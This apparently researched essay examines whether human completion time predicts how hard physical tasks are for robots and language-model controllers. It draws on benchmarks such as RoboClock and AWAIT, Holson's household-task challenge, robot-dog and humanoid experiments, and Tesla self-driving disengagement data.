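RoboClock keeps its simulation running while a model computes its next move, whereas most simulators pause. Its 60 tasks use two simulated arms in laboratory, home, hospital, factory and game settings, and every task has a time requirement. Some tasks must be done within a window of time, such as turning off a tap when the water reaches a mark. Others require a quick reaction, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a warning, or a steady rate of work, such as keeping a ball machine stocked.

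Zhao and colleagues scored each system in three ways, with ten attempts per task at the easiest level:

| System | Completed, ignoring time limits | On time, clock paused during computation | On time, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 16.5% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 12.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |

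People teleoperating the simulated arms completed every task and met the time limits 96% of the time. The arms were therefore capable of the work, and the limitation was in the models controlling them. Even without time limits, the best of these models failed three quarters of its attempts.

Tighter time limits make the same task harder. When Zhao and colleagues moved from the easy level to the hard one, Gemini's rate of physical completion barely changed, from 24.5% to 22.5%. Its on-time rate fell from 18.2% to 11.3% with the clock paused and from 8.2% to 1.5% with the clock running, although its connection speed may have differed between the two runs with the clock running. For most of these tasks, a tighter deadline doesn't change how long a person needs, so human completion time doesn't capture this source of difficulty.

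RoboClock also gives some idea of how success varies with task length. A scripted controller with perfect knowledge of the scene typically needs about two seconds to complete a reaction task and about 45 seconds to complete one that demands a steady rate of work. With time limits ignored, Gemini completed 36.3% of the reaction tasks and 7.6% of the steady-rate tasks. Treating the controller's times as human times gives a slope of about 0.4, which is below the software value but well above zero.

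This estimate is very rough. It compares two kinds of task, and many of the longer tasks repeat a short action, such as placing 15 balls in a rack. METR would not count that repetition as a longer task. GPT-6 Astra completed none of the steady-rate tasks, so the same calculation gives no finite slope for that model.

With the clock running, some models could not complete the quickest tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared Gemini and GPT-6 Astra at slower and faster connection speeds. Faster replies helped only on tasks that left time for more than one reply, and scores stayed at zero on tasks that required a response within a few seconds. Every system in the table also scored zero on the steady-rate tasks. A curve that falls steadily with human completion time can't describe these results, because success disappeared at both ends of the range.

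Changing the length of a wait caused another kind of failure. After training on demonstrations of film development, π0.5 succeeded in six of ten attempts at leaving the film in a chemical bath for the required 12 seconds and then moving it. When Zhao and colleagues changed the instruction to 15 seconds, it failed all ten attempts, lifting the film at about the time it had learned from the demonstrations. It also failed every attempt when they shortened the wait to nine seconds. Waiting three seconds more or less makes hardly any difference to how difficult the task is for a person.

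### A quarter of a second to catch a ruler

Zhan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, examined deadlines more closely with a benchmark called AWAIT. Each of its 18 tasks has an action window, the interval during which the robot can still succeed. In one task, the robot must take a simulated pan of milk off the heat before it boils over. The shortest window, for catching a falling ruler, averages 0.255 seconds, while several tasks allow 25 seconds or more.

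Five people operated the simulated arms and averaged 85.4% overall, but only 67.2% on the six tasks in which the window for acting opens without warning, such as those with the ruler and a falling cup. Zhan and colleagues also tested four ways of controlling the arms with language models, each with two different models. All eight combinations scored zero in real time.

They failed even to enter a three-digit code within its 30-second window. One round of decision-making with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 12 to 131 seconds on average, depending on the control method, and many tasks need several rounds. When Zhan and colleagues counted computation as running ten times faster, the best combination reached 36.1%. At a hundred times faster, the best score was 50.8%.

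In another experiment they ignored the actual computing time and charged a fixed delay for every decision. This made it possible to compare tasks while keeping the delay small in relation to each window. The scores below are averages over the four control methods, all using GPT-6.1 Sol, with delays of less than 6% of the window:

| Task | Window | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a falling ruler | 0.25 seconds | 46% |
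| Catch a falling cup | 0.78 seconds | 48% |
| Take milk off the heat | 15 seconds | 58% |
| Enter a code | 30 seconds | 64% |
| Pick a block from a conveyor | 37 seconds | 53% |

The windows differ by a factor of more than 100, but success changes little, and the tasks with the longest windows are if anything slightly easier. A window only sets an upper limit on how long a successful person can take once it opens, so it is not the same as human time. The results still suggest that quick reactions aren't especially hard for these systems when thinking time isn't an obstacle. The ruler task removed that obstacle by assuming a delay of eight milliseconds per decision, far less than any tested system needs. The gripper also started in position around the ruler and only had to close.

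If slow computation causes failures on brief tasks, faster chips or smaller models could remove many of those failures at once. The trend in robotic time horizons might then show a jump without any improvement in the robot's skill with objects.

### From the simulator to a real arm

Teleoperation shows only that a simulated body can do a task. In AWAIT, the software that built the scenes estimated the objects' weights and contact properties, and formulas determine how a balloon inflates or glue dries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that RoboClock simplifies some processes and compresses some time scales. Success in either benchmark may depend on contacts that behave more predictably than real ones. People are also generally slower when working through robot arms than when using their hands, so teleoperation times would be a poor substitute for the time a person takes by hand.

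Zhao and colleagues did run a small trial on a real arm, with six language models and ten attempts per task. The models ranked in the same order by average task progress as they had in simulation. For four of the six tasks the trial includes a standard human time, which allows a direct comparison with success:

| Task | Human time | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
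| Put a lemon in a basket after a red signal | 2.1 seconds | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Put a cube in a box | 3.2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Put four rolling toy fruits in a basket | 5.4 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sort eight pegs by color | 18.2 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures ignore the time limits, which none of the models met on any of the four tasks. The two tasks that take people longest were the hardest for the models, as a time measure predicts. But the lemon and the cube were an inversion for all three models in the table, which did worse on the lemon even though it takes a person less time. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is not in the table, did better on the lemon (40%) than on the cube (10%).

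Success also falls far more steeply between the cube and the fruits than the software curve predicts. Human time rises from 3.2 to 5.4 seconds, about three quarters of a doubling. With a slope of 0.6, a system that succeeds 95% of the time on the cube should still succeed about 92% of the time on the fruits, but Gemini and GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 of their combined attempts. There are four fruits and they roll, but these differences from the cube add little to human time.

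The robot's slowness may explain part of the failure on the pegs. In a separate single run of the lemon task, the three models that delivered the lemon took 46 to 78 seconds after the signal. At that pace, moving eight pegs would take roughly six to ten minutes, and Zhao and colleagues allowed at most ten minutes per attempt.

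## Trials of everyday hand skills on real robots

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged robot builders to complete 15 household tasks, such as getting through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. He filmed himself doing the tasks and allowed robots ten times as long as he had taken. Testing human time as a difficulty measure requires real objects and a timed person, and the challenge has both. Holson also gave each task a bronze, silver or gold medal according to how hard he expected it to be for robots, which provides an alternative measure of difficulty.

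### Medals as forecasts

Holson looked for tasks that he thought would require more than robots could already do. In the usual training method, a person teleoperates a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and trains a neural network to imitate the recordings. Robots trained this way could fold towels, but they had no sense of touch or force feedback at the wrist, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and were accurate only to about one to three centimeters.

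He also meant the medals as predictions. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two and silver and gold ones over the next six months, with the hardest taking a year or a year and a half. In his original post, he gave a longer estimate of 3 to 10 years for one gold task, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out.

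An expert can consider difficulties that human completion time does not reflect. Holson noted that the shirt would need a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit inside a sleeve, a requirement that adds nothing to a person's time. But his medals also depend on which robots and methods he had in mind. A reader of his newsletter, General Robots, pointed out that an old Boston Dynamics video might already satisfy the gold door task if the rules did not require a humanoid or machine learning. Holson had once programmed a robot to get through such a door, but it took more than four minutes, which was over his limit, and needed a special doorstop.

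To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The first robot to do a task won the medal, so one success was enough. A robot that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 tries. The medals alone are therefore very weak evidence of reliability.

IHMC Robotics claimed the first medal in October 2025, when its robot went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Holson had expected someone to do this by December. Sunday Robotics later completed another bronze task, rolling up matched socks.

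### Physical Intelligence's attempt

Physical Intelligence won most of the other medals. In December 2025 the company showed its robots doing 11 of the tasks. It had fine-tuned its latest robot foundation model, based on π0.6, on demonstrations of each task, with less than nine hours of data for most tasks. For the sock task, according to Understanding AI (2026), the company used 176 successful demonstrations collected over about eight hours, or about one every 2.7 minutes.

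Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. The baseline without robot pretraining had no successes and made 9% progress. The company says its robots were often inconsistent and that it had not done everything possible to raise success rates. A success rate of about half is also usual for this kind of training. A month earlier, Physical Intelligence (2025) had written that demonstrations alone make it fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time.

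Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 tasks, while Understanding AI reports 10. The difference is almost certainly due to the orange-peeling task. Holson's rules require the robot to peel the orange without a tool, but the company's gripper couldn't do this, so the robot used a metal tool. Physical Intelligence does not count this as a success, and the correct number under the rules is 10.

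Even that number is somewhat lenient. In Holson's version of the key task, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot must get the right key into the lock without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it around. The company also used a robot fixed in place for some tasks that Holson had intended for mobile robots, but it argues that a mobile base would not have made them harder.

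If a successful attempt counts as 100% progress, the reported success and progress figures imply that failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average. Under Ord's constant failure rate, a 52% success rate would go with average progress of about 73%, close to the reported 72%. But a single hard contact about two fifths of the way through every task would fit just as well. Nobody can tell whether longer tasks were riskier or particular contacts caused the failures unless the company publishes where each attempt failed.

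### Slow hands without a sense of force

The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all tasks, according to Understanding AI. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives Physical Intelligence's times as 66 seconds for the key task and 2 minutes 46 seconds for the orange task. If the four-to-ten ratio holds for the key task, a person would need about 7 to 17 seconds.

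Holson was surprised that the robots could do the tasks with the equipment they had. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a passage, evidently his, listing his mistakes. He had thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would need force feedback, that keys and socks would need hands with many fingers, and that cleaning a gripper would need a robot built to get wet. Physical Intelligence did all of these tasks with cameras and pincer grippers. Holson told Scientific American that the robot can infer forces by using a wrist camera to see how its rubber fingertips and the objects deform. When spreading peanut butter, for example, it can see the knife press into the bread.

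This may work only because the robot is slow. A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) argues that working at human speed depends on controlling forces, and that robots based on machine learning have made little use of force control. Physical Intelligence's results don't contradict this, since its robots were much slower than humans and Holson's time limit was long enough for them to avoid the problem.

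### A horizon from a 52% success rate

Because the average success rate is so close to 50%, the horizon depends much less on the assumed slope than it did for RLBench. If all the tasks took a person equally long, the horizon would be 1.1 times that length with a slope of 0.6 and 1.7 times that length with a slope of 0.1. Holson's wife spent about an hour filming him, so few of his tasks can have taken more than a few minutes. Physical Intelligence's system therefore probably had a horizon between ten seconds and a few minutes on tasks it had trained for.

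I would trust this estimate for little more than its order of magnitude. The average could combine tasks that nearly always worked with others that hardly ever did. The estimate also depends on how hard the company tried. In a post copied by LunarCrush, Physical Intelligence claims that reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through practice, can cut failures on its hardest tasks by up to half. Halving the failures here would have raised the success rate to 76% and, with a slope of 0.6, more than tripled the horizon.

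More importantly, Physical Intelligence's robots had hours of practice at each task before being tested on it, whereas METR does not train models on each task first. The robots' time horizon on unfamiliar chores would be shorter, and they might not have one at all.

### The 2026 tasks

Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* in January 2026, after most of the medals had been won. They include separating an egg yolk, hammering in a nail and getting into a car. One bronze task is opening a granola bar, which Holson added after his wife, a preschool teacher, told him that small children need help with snack packaging. A silver task is turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it.

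Three of the tasks require fast movement, which none of the 2025 tasks did. A robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, drive a nail flush with the wood, or throw a yo-yo. Allowing ten times the human time doesn't help a robot catch the egg, because the egg's flight determines how long the robot has. Putting a cover on a duvet is a much slower task, which a colleague had proposed to Holson in 2018 as the ultimate manipulation challenge. The limit is 46 minutes, so Holson must have taken about 4.6 minutes himself.

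Holson also changed the rules in ways that affect the evidence. Commenters had complained that robots in the cleaning tasks waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so he added a ketchup spill that robots must clean up without leaving residue. But he gave up on requiring videos at normal speed because robot companies kept speeding them up.

More than seven months later, in late summer 2026, Understanding AI reported no known announcement of a solution to any of the 2026 tasks. At that year's World Humanoid Robot Games, robots had already run 100 meters faster than any human. Nearly all of the 2025 tasks were solved within three months, which suggests that the new tasks are much harder. However, an unclaimed medal may only mean that no company has spent the days needed to collect demonstrations.

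### Did the stopwatch or the expert do better?

Most of the human times below are estimates, because the duvet limit is the only time Holson published in writing. The estimates for the sock, key and orange are based on Physical Intelligence's times in Machine Heart and the four-to-tenfold difference in speed. The bounds for the two doors follow from the ten-times rule.

| Task | Human time | Medal | Outcome |
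|---|---|---|---|
| Round-knob push door | At least 1.8 seconds | Bronze, 2025 | IHMC Robotics, 18 seconds |
| Use a key | About 7–17 seconds | Gold, 2025 | Physical Intelligence, using two grippers |
| Turn a sock inside out | About 9–23 seconds | Silver, 2025 | Physical Intelligence |
| Self-closing pull door | Less than about 25 seconds | Gold, 2025 | Physical Intelligence |
| Peel an orange | About 17–42 seconds | Gold, 2025 | Physical Intelligence, with a disallowed tool |
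| Peanut butter sandwich | Not stated | Silver, 2025 | Physical Intelligence |
| Hang a dress shirt | Not stated | Gold, 2025 | Unclaimed in January 2026 |
| Take out the trash | At most 5 minutes | Silver, 2026 | No known solution by late summer 2026 |
| Put on a duvet cover | 4.6 minutes | Gold, 2026 | No known solution by late summer 2026 |

By January 2026, robots had completed all five bronze tasks from 2025, four of the five silver ones and three of the five gold ones, if the easier version of the key task counts. This is the order Holson predicted, but it is weak evidence, because two failures placed at random among the ten bronze and gold tasks would both be gold about 22% of the time. Difficulty probably doesn't explain why one silver task, a self-closing door that opens away from the robot, remained unclaimed. Holson considered it easier than the gold door that Physical Intelligence's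 robot got through.

Holson judged difficulty best on the two gold tasks that the robots failed. The sleeve was too narrow for Physical Intelligence's gripper, as he had warned, and he had said that peeling an orange needs fingertips that are both strong and precise. Human completion time could not have predicted either problem. A person can peel an orange in well under a minute, almost certainly less time than it takes to make a sandwich, yet the robot could make the sandwich within the rules and could not peel the orange. A different gripper might remove this reversal.

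Human time was a better guide to difficulty for the sandwich and the key. Holson rated the key harder (gold) than the sandwich (silver), but Physical Intelligence thinks the sandwich was harder. The robot has to open the jar, scoop and spread the peanut butter, cut the sandwich and close the jar again. These steps also take a person longer than unlocking a door. The company did not publish separate success rates that would confirm its view.

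Holson was right that the new tasks would be harder than the earlier ones. Human completion times would have implied that only some of them were harder. A person opens a granola bar in a few seconds and catches an egg in about one, so both should have been easier than the sandwich. If companies have seriously tried these tasks, they are clear inversions.

On this thin evidence, the expert ranked the tasks slightly better than human time would have. He was much less accurate about when robots would complete them. Holson wrote in January that robots had completed the 2025 tasks about a year and three months sooner than he expected. His errors also varied between tasks, so they could affect the ranking as well as the dates. Robots immediately completed tasks that he thought needed force sensors or many fingers, but the dress shirt task took longer. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence,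 told Understanding AI that people in general, himself included, are bad at judging what is impressive in robotics.

An expert's rating is also a poor unit for measuring a trend, because it changes with the expert's experience. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. A bronze medal from 2026 seems to represent a harder task than most gold medals from 2025. A human completion time of forty seconds means the same in both years, even if it predicts less well which tasks a robot will fail.

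Neither measure has been tested fairly here, because Holson deliberately chose tasks just beyond what robots could do. His longest tasks take a person about five minutes, and neither list includes anything like painting a room. Understanding AI reports that the most impressive robot demonstrations generally involve tasks that take people several minutes at most, and that the memory of Physical Intelligence's latest model can cover up to 15 minutes of its past actions.

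A few companies have shown longer sequences. According to Robots and Startups, Figure says that a robot running its Helix 02 model performed 61 walking and object-handling actions in four minutes without help. If a robot couldn't recover from mistakes, it would need to succeed at nearly 99% of its individual actions to complete such a sequence half the time, and a video of one good run can't establish that level of reliability.

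### Another sock, another table

Success at one of Holson's tasks also may not extend to slightly different conditions. He told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He thinks each step toward working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data, so collecting it takes weeks or months instead of days. A person who can turn one sock inside out can do it with nearly any sock, so human completion time doesn't reflect how hard it is for a robot to handle that variety.

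Another reader of General Robots objected that a company with enough good demonstrations can train a robot to do almost any single task, so a list of tasks is a poor test of a general-purpose robot. This is a fair criticism of the medals, but it doesn't justify dismissing the December results, because the same fine-tuning failed without robot pretraining.

Rival companies have since claimed to need fewer demonstrations. Machine Heart reports that a robot from the Chinese company Star Motion Era turned a sock inside out after 120 demonstrations and peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds. If the peeling met Holson's rules, only one of the two failures among the 2025 gold tasks would remain. The article gives no success rate, and orange peeling was still on Holson's list of unclaimed medals in January 2026.

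Two American companies made much stronger claims in August 2026, both reported by Understanding AI. Generalist said its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI said its S1 model could do the same from one video, for tasks up to ten minutes long. The report includes no success rates for either claim, and it doesn't specify whether the ten minutes is the robot's time or a person's. If it is the robot's, and the robot works four to ten times slower than a person, the longest tasks would take a person 1 to 2.5 minutes.

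Generalist had already impressed roboticists in March with a robot that put a phone into its box and took it out again. The company said it had prepared the demonstration in a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, thinks the problem of handling new backgrounds is basically solved, at least for his company. He is less sure about new objects, such as a backpack with buckles when the robot has learned to put a lunchbox into one with a zip. Most people would take about the same time with either backpack.

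If learning from one demonstration works as well as the companies suggest, testing human time as a difficulty measure on a fair sample of everyday chores would take much less work. Physical Intelligence used up to nine hours of data per task, so preparing a robot for a hundred chores with its method could take up to 900 hours of demonstrations. With the newer models, a hundred demonstrations might be enough.

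## Language models guiding a body

A robot may fail to make coffee because of clumsy hands, poor sight or a bad plan, and its success rate alone doesn't show which. In 2025 Phil, a blogger in London, ruled out clumsy hands by acting as the body for a language model. He stood inside his front door, sent photos from his phone to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and followed its instructions for making a cup of coffee in his flat.

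### Coffee in an unfamiliar flat

Claude sent Phil into the living room, the bathroom and a bedroom before it found the kitchen. It mistook a jar of cocoa powder for instant coffee, and recognized the mistake only when he sent a close-up. It also mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle. The real kettle was on a counter that Claude never asked to see, so Phil boiled the water in the saucepan. Claude had him light the back right burner while the pan was on the front right one, and he eventually moved the pan without being told to.

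A reader of the post estimated a time horizon from these mistakes. The reader counted three that Claude could not have recovered from without help: failing to find its way between rooms, choosing the wrong burner, and mistaking what was probably salt for bottles of milk. The reader guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which gives one failure every 2.3 human minutes. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is ln 2 times that, or about 1.6 minutes, with a 95% interval, calculated by Claude, of 33 seconds to 8 minutes. The reader noted that the estimate was below the RLBench trend. Rounded up, it matches the two-minute figure in METR's note.

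The interval accounts only for chance in the number of failures and assumes the rest of the calculation is right. Counting the kettle as a fourth failure would shorten the horizon to 1.2 minutes. Leaving out the salt failure, which a photo of the bottles might have prevented, would lengthen it to 2.4 minutes. The seven-minute figure is a guess, and Phil admits that he sometimes helped Claude by interpreting vague instructions generously.

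Another reader repeated the test with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in a smaller, less messy flat and reported no real mistakes. One flawless trial barely rules out even the 1.6-minute horizon estimated from Claude's trial, because a system with that horizon would get through seven minutes without a failure about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, a 20-minute horizon is unlikely for Claude Sonnet 4.5, since a system with that horizon would fail three times in seven minutes only 0.2% of the time.

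Nobody tested a person in Claude's place. One reader expected a moderately skilled person to do better, but not by much, because giving instructions from occasional photos is hard. The seven-minute estimate is for someone who can look around freely. Phil pointed out that he had walked past the kitchen door between two photos and would have noticed it himself, while Claude did not get a proper view of it until much later. Some of the failures may therefore come from the photos rather than the model.

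In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) also tested language models separately from a robot's low-level control and found that people still do better. Andon Labs, where the researchers work, reports that its office robot can solve math questions that none of its staff can, but keeps driving off the stairs when they ask it to clean the office.

### How much of the body the model controls

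In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models control of several robot bodies, most of them simulated. They varied how much of the work the model had to do. In the hardest version, it set the force at every joint. In easier ones, it wrote a program to control the joints, trained a controller by reinforcement learning, or gave simple commands to a controller that someone else had trained. Most combinations of model and task got 35 trials. Anthropic published the study and made half of the models tested.

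Legged robots were very hard for the models to control directly. Keeping a robot dog upright in real time would require about 83 commands a second, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the models computed. With these pauses, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the dog balanced but could not make it stand up. Programs written by the best models balanced it for nearly two seconds, close to the full length of the test. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, which takes most adults a few seconds.

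The arm trials are better evidence about the models' sight, because an arm bolted to a table can't fall over and the objects stay where they are while a model computes. The models had to complete 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by moving a gripper a little at a time. After each movement they received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Each model made 200 attempts. The models completed the full task in 0 to 5.5% of attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate. Newer models often reached or touched the right object before failing.

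Mythos Preview's success on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it had a simple pointing tool, which let it place a small cross on the gripper's camera image and ask which object was there and how far away it was. With a slope of 0.6, that rise corresponds to a tenfold increase in the time horizon, without any change to the model or the arm. Depth maps and colored outlines of the objects made little difference, although they contain much of the same information.

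Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a robot foundation model that proposes arm movements from images and an instruction. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal. Every language model did far better this way than alone, but worse than MolmoAct without supervision. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often. Its judgment was useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself, where Mythos Preview succeeded in some attempts.

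With a trained controller handling the legs, the models could also steer the robot dog through simulated mazes and search for objects. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven such tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40. Every model tested scored higher when given the robot's heading in degrees. On a real robot dog, no model completed one loop of an office corridor, a walk that probably takes a person a minute or two. The models missed openings, or continued as though the robot had turned a corner when it had not.

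### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight Anthropic researchers, none with much robotics experience, tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four, gave both teams the same kind of dog, and let only one team use Claude. Each team had to connect a laptop to the dog's camera and laser sensor, write a program to steer the dog, track its position, detect the ball, and finally make the dog retrieve the ball by itself. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Neither team got the dog to retrieve the ball by itself.

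In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The previous year's model, Opus 4.1, had failed to connect to the robot, which was a preliminary step.

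These results fit a software horizon of hours better than a physical horizon of minutes, because nearly all the work was programming. The human times would also be much shorter for someone who already knew the robot. The team without Claude spent hours trying to connect to the robot, partly because of wrong information online, until the organizers gave them a hint.

Opus 4.7 still failed to retrieve the ball. Its program got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but without enough control. The volunteers learned to nudge the ball home with a handheld controller, but that doesn't make this an inversion, because Claude had to write a program to do the steering, and the human teams failed at that too. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a working program, but Ilie and colleagues don't report how long it took, so it is unclear whether the failed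 task was shorter or longer than the ones Claude completed.

For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs divided the job of finding and following a person with an indoor drone into five programming tasks and compared 15 models with baseline programs that its staff had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the baseline at least once on each of four tasks: locating the drone, navigating, detecting the person and following them. On the fifth, building a 3D model of the office from video, the best result was about 47% of the baseline. In a real flight, Fable 5 steered the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

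### A humanoid with preset commands

*HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) connects the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B to a humanoid robot through a fixed set of commands. The model can set the robot's crouch, lean, hand positions, gaze and walking target, while other software plans the motion and keeps the robot balanced. It can also select any point in the camera image and receive that point's position in the room.

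Lu and colleagues changed one part of this system at a time, mostly on six simulated tasks of picking up and moving objects from a benchmark called SIMPLE:

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on five general kinds of task | 3.3% | 51.1% |
| Then add five demonstrations of each test task | 51.1% | 95.0% |
| Take away position measurement, with general training only | 51.1% | 2.8% |
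| Replace the balance and movement software, with scripted programs giving the commands | 97.9% | 12.9–27.9% |

The last row includes some of the training tasks as well as the six SIMPLE tasks. The short horizon has no single cause, because losing either measurement or accurate movement made most attempts fail. Training also mattered, since Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model without it, completed only 12.2% of attempts. A person's time for these tasks would be the same in every row.

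The robot was also slow. The benchmark's time limits suit controllers that adjust their movements many times a second, whereas this model gives a command, waits for it to finish and looks again. Lu and colleagues therefore allowed 45 seconds of simulated time for every SIMPLE task. These are the average times of successful attempts after training with ten demonstrations per task:

| Task | Official limit | Time taken |
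|---|---|---|
| Pick up a box from a low table, starting beside it | 8 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Walk to a low table and pick up a box | 16 seconds | 14.0 seconds |
| Walk to a table and pick up a box | 16 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Pass a box between hands and put it in a basket | 16 seconds | 31.4 seconds |
| Carry a box to a basket on another table | 24 seconds | 31.6 seconds |
| Pick up a can from a table | 27 seconds | 14.2 seconds |

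This version of the system succeeded in 98.9% of attempts with the longer time limit. Under the official limits, it would have failed three of the six tasks almost every time and succeeded in only about half of attempts overall. Since a horizon is measured in human time, allowing the system extra time is reasonable for tasks in which nothing else is moving.

The two low-table tasks also show that the easier task for a person can be the harder one for a robot. A person should finish sooner when starting at the table than when they have to walk to it. The robot took longer when it started beside the table because the table's edge was below its camera's view, so it stepped back to look and then forward again to grasp the box.

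A real humanoid guided by the model carried a box between two tables in 13 of 20 attempts and walked around obstacles to a stool in 6 of 10. If carrying the box takes a person five to ten seconds and the slope is 0.6, a 65% success rate gives a horizon of 10 to 20 seconds. Successful carries took the robot about a minute on average. The language model's decisions took 19% of that time, and capturing images took another 19%, mostly spent waiting for the robot's body to stop moving. A faster model would have saved at most about 12 seconds.

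### What takes a person no time

Human time should reflect planning fairly well, since each extra step adds to it. Planning does not seem to be the main weakness of these models. Giving them more time to reason changed little in most of Berman and colleagues' tests, although it raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by nearly 14 points. But their plans also failed in a test that needed no camera, in which the models were given a map of a corridor and had to write out all the robot's movements in advance. Practice helped on a simple L-shaped route, but on a harder course neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

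Seeing and balancing add almost nothing to a person's completion time, which also doesn't account for how slowly a model replies. The pointing tool, the compass reading and the drone's failed map all suggest that judging where things are is a large part of a model's difficulty. In a note for METR, Kwa likewise cites poor perception as one reason models have much shorter time horizons when they operate a computer by looking at its screen.

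Lu and colleagues' results suggest that poor sight hurts performance more on some physical tasks than on others, which can make human time a less reliable ranking of difficulty. They also tested their model on four tasks from another benchmark, HumanoidArena, which involve more walking and less grasping. The official time limits there average about 30 seconds, compared with 18 for SIMPLE, so the tasks probably take people longer too. With position measurement, the model completed 51.1% of the shorter SIMPLE tasks and 42.5% of the longer HumanoidArena tasks, as human time would predict. Without it, the order reversed, with success falling to 2.8% on the shorter tasks and 27.5% on the longer ones.

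This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks differ in more than length. It still suggests that human time may be better at ranking physical tasks by difficulty once robots can judge positions reliably, because more of the remaining failures would then depend on how many steps a task has.

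## Driving progress stated as a time horizon

Driving is the only kind of physical work for which METR gives a numerical time-horizon trend. The estimate is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when necessary. Cars supply far more data than kitchen robots do. FSD also drives at about the speed of a human driver, so it takes nearly the same time as a person to complete a trip.

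### From miles to minutes

Tesla had never released figures on how often drivers take over, according to Electrek, so METR used reports that volunteers submit to a website. For each version of the software, METR took the average distance between disengagements, leaving out versions with few city or highway miles. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at a one-hour task.

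Suppose drivers take over once every 100 miles in the city. At 30 mph, that is once every 200 minutes. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is ln 2 times that interval, or about 139 minutes.

METR also gave city and highway miles equal weight, so that a version wouldn't look better just because its volunteers drove more on highways. If the same drivers take over once every 300 miles on the highway, then 300 miles on each kind of road take 15 hours and include four disengagements. That is one disengagement every 225 minutes, which gives a horizon of 156 minutes.

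By this method, Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year up to 2025, or one every 20 months or so. Software horizons doubled almost three times as fast, every 207 days. A preliminary version of the driving estimate had shown a sixfold improvement in three years, which is a doubling every 14 months. At 0.6 doublings a year, the improvement over three years would be only 3.5-fold, so the growth rate is a rough estimate.

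METR was more concerned that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The estimate therefore describes Tesla's product rather than the best self-driving technology. METR could not estimate Waymo's time horizon because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

### The trend after 2025

The slow trend did not last. Roth analyzed the volunteers' data up to June 2026 in a personal blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. The table gives the city miles between critical disengagements, in which the driver took over for safety, and the time horizon calculated from those miles using METR's city speed and a factor of ln 2.

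| FSD version | City miles per critical disengagement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 121 | 2.8 hours |
| 12.5 | 129 | 3 hours |
| 13.2 | 217 | 5 hours |
| 14.1 | 4,109 | 95 hours |
| 14.2 | 696 | 16 hours |
| 14.3 | 853 | 20 hours |

The value for version 14.1 is not credible. Only a small group of early users had that version, and Roth attributes the peak to a few unusually clean drives. Roth calls the value's margin of error extremely wide, but the interval in the accompanying code is only about 1% either way. An interval that narrow would require some 20,000 recorded disengagements. The intervals for the other versions may be wrong too.

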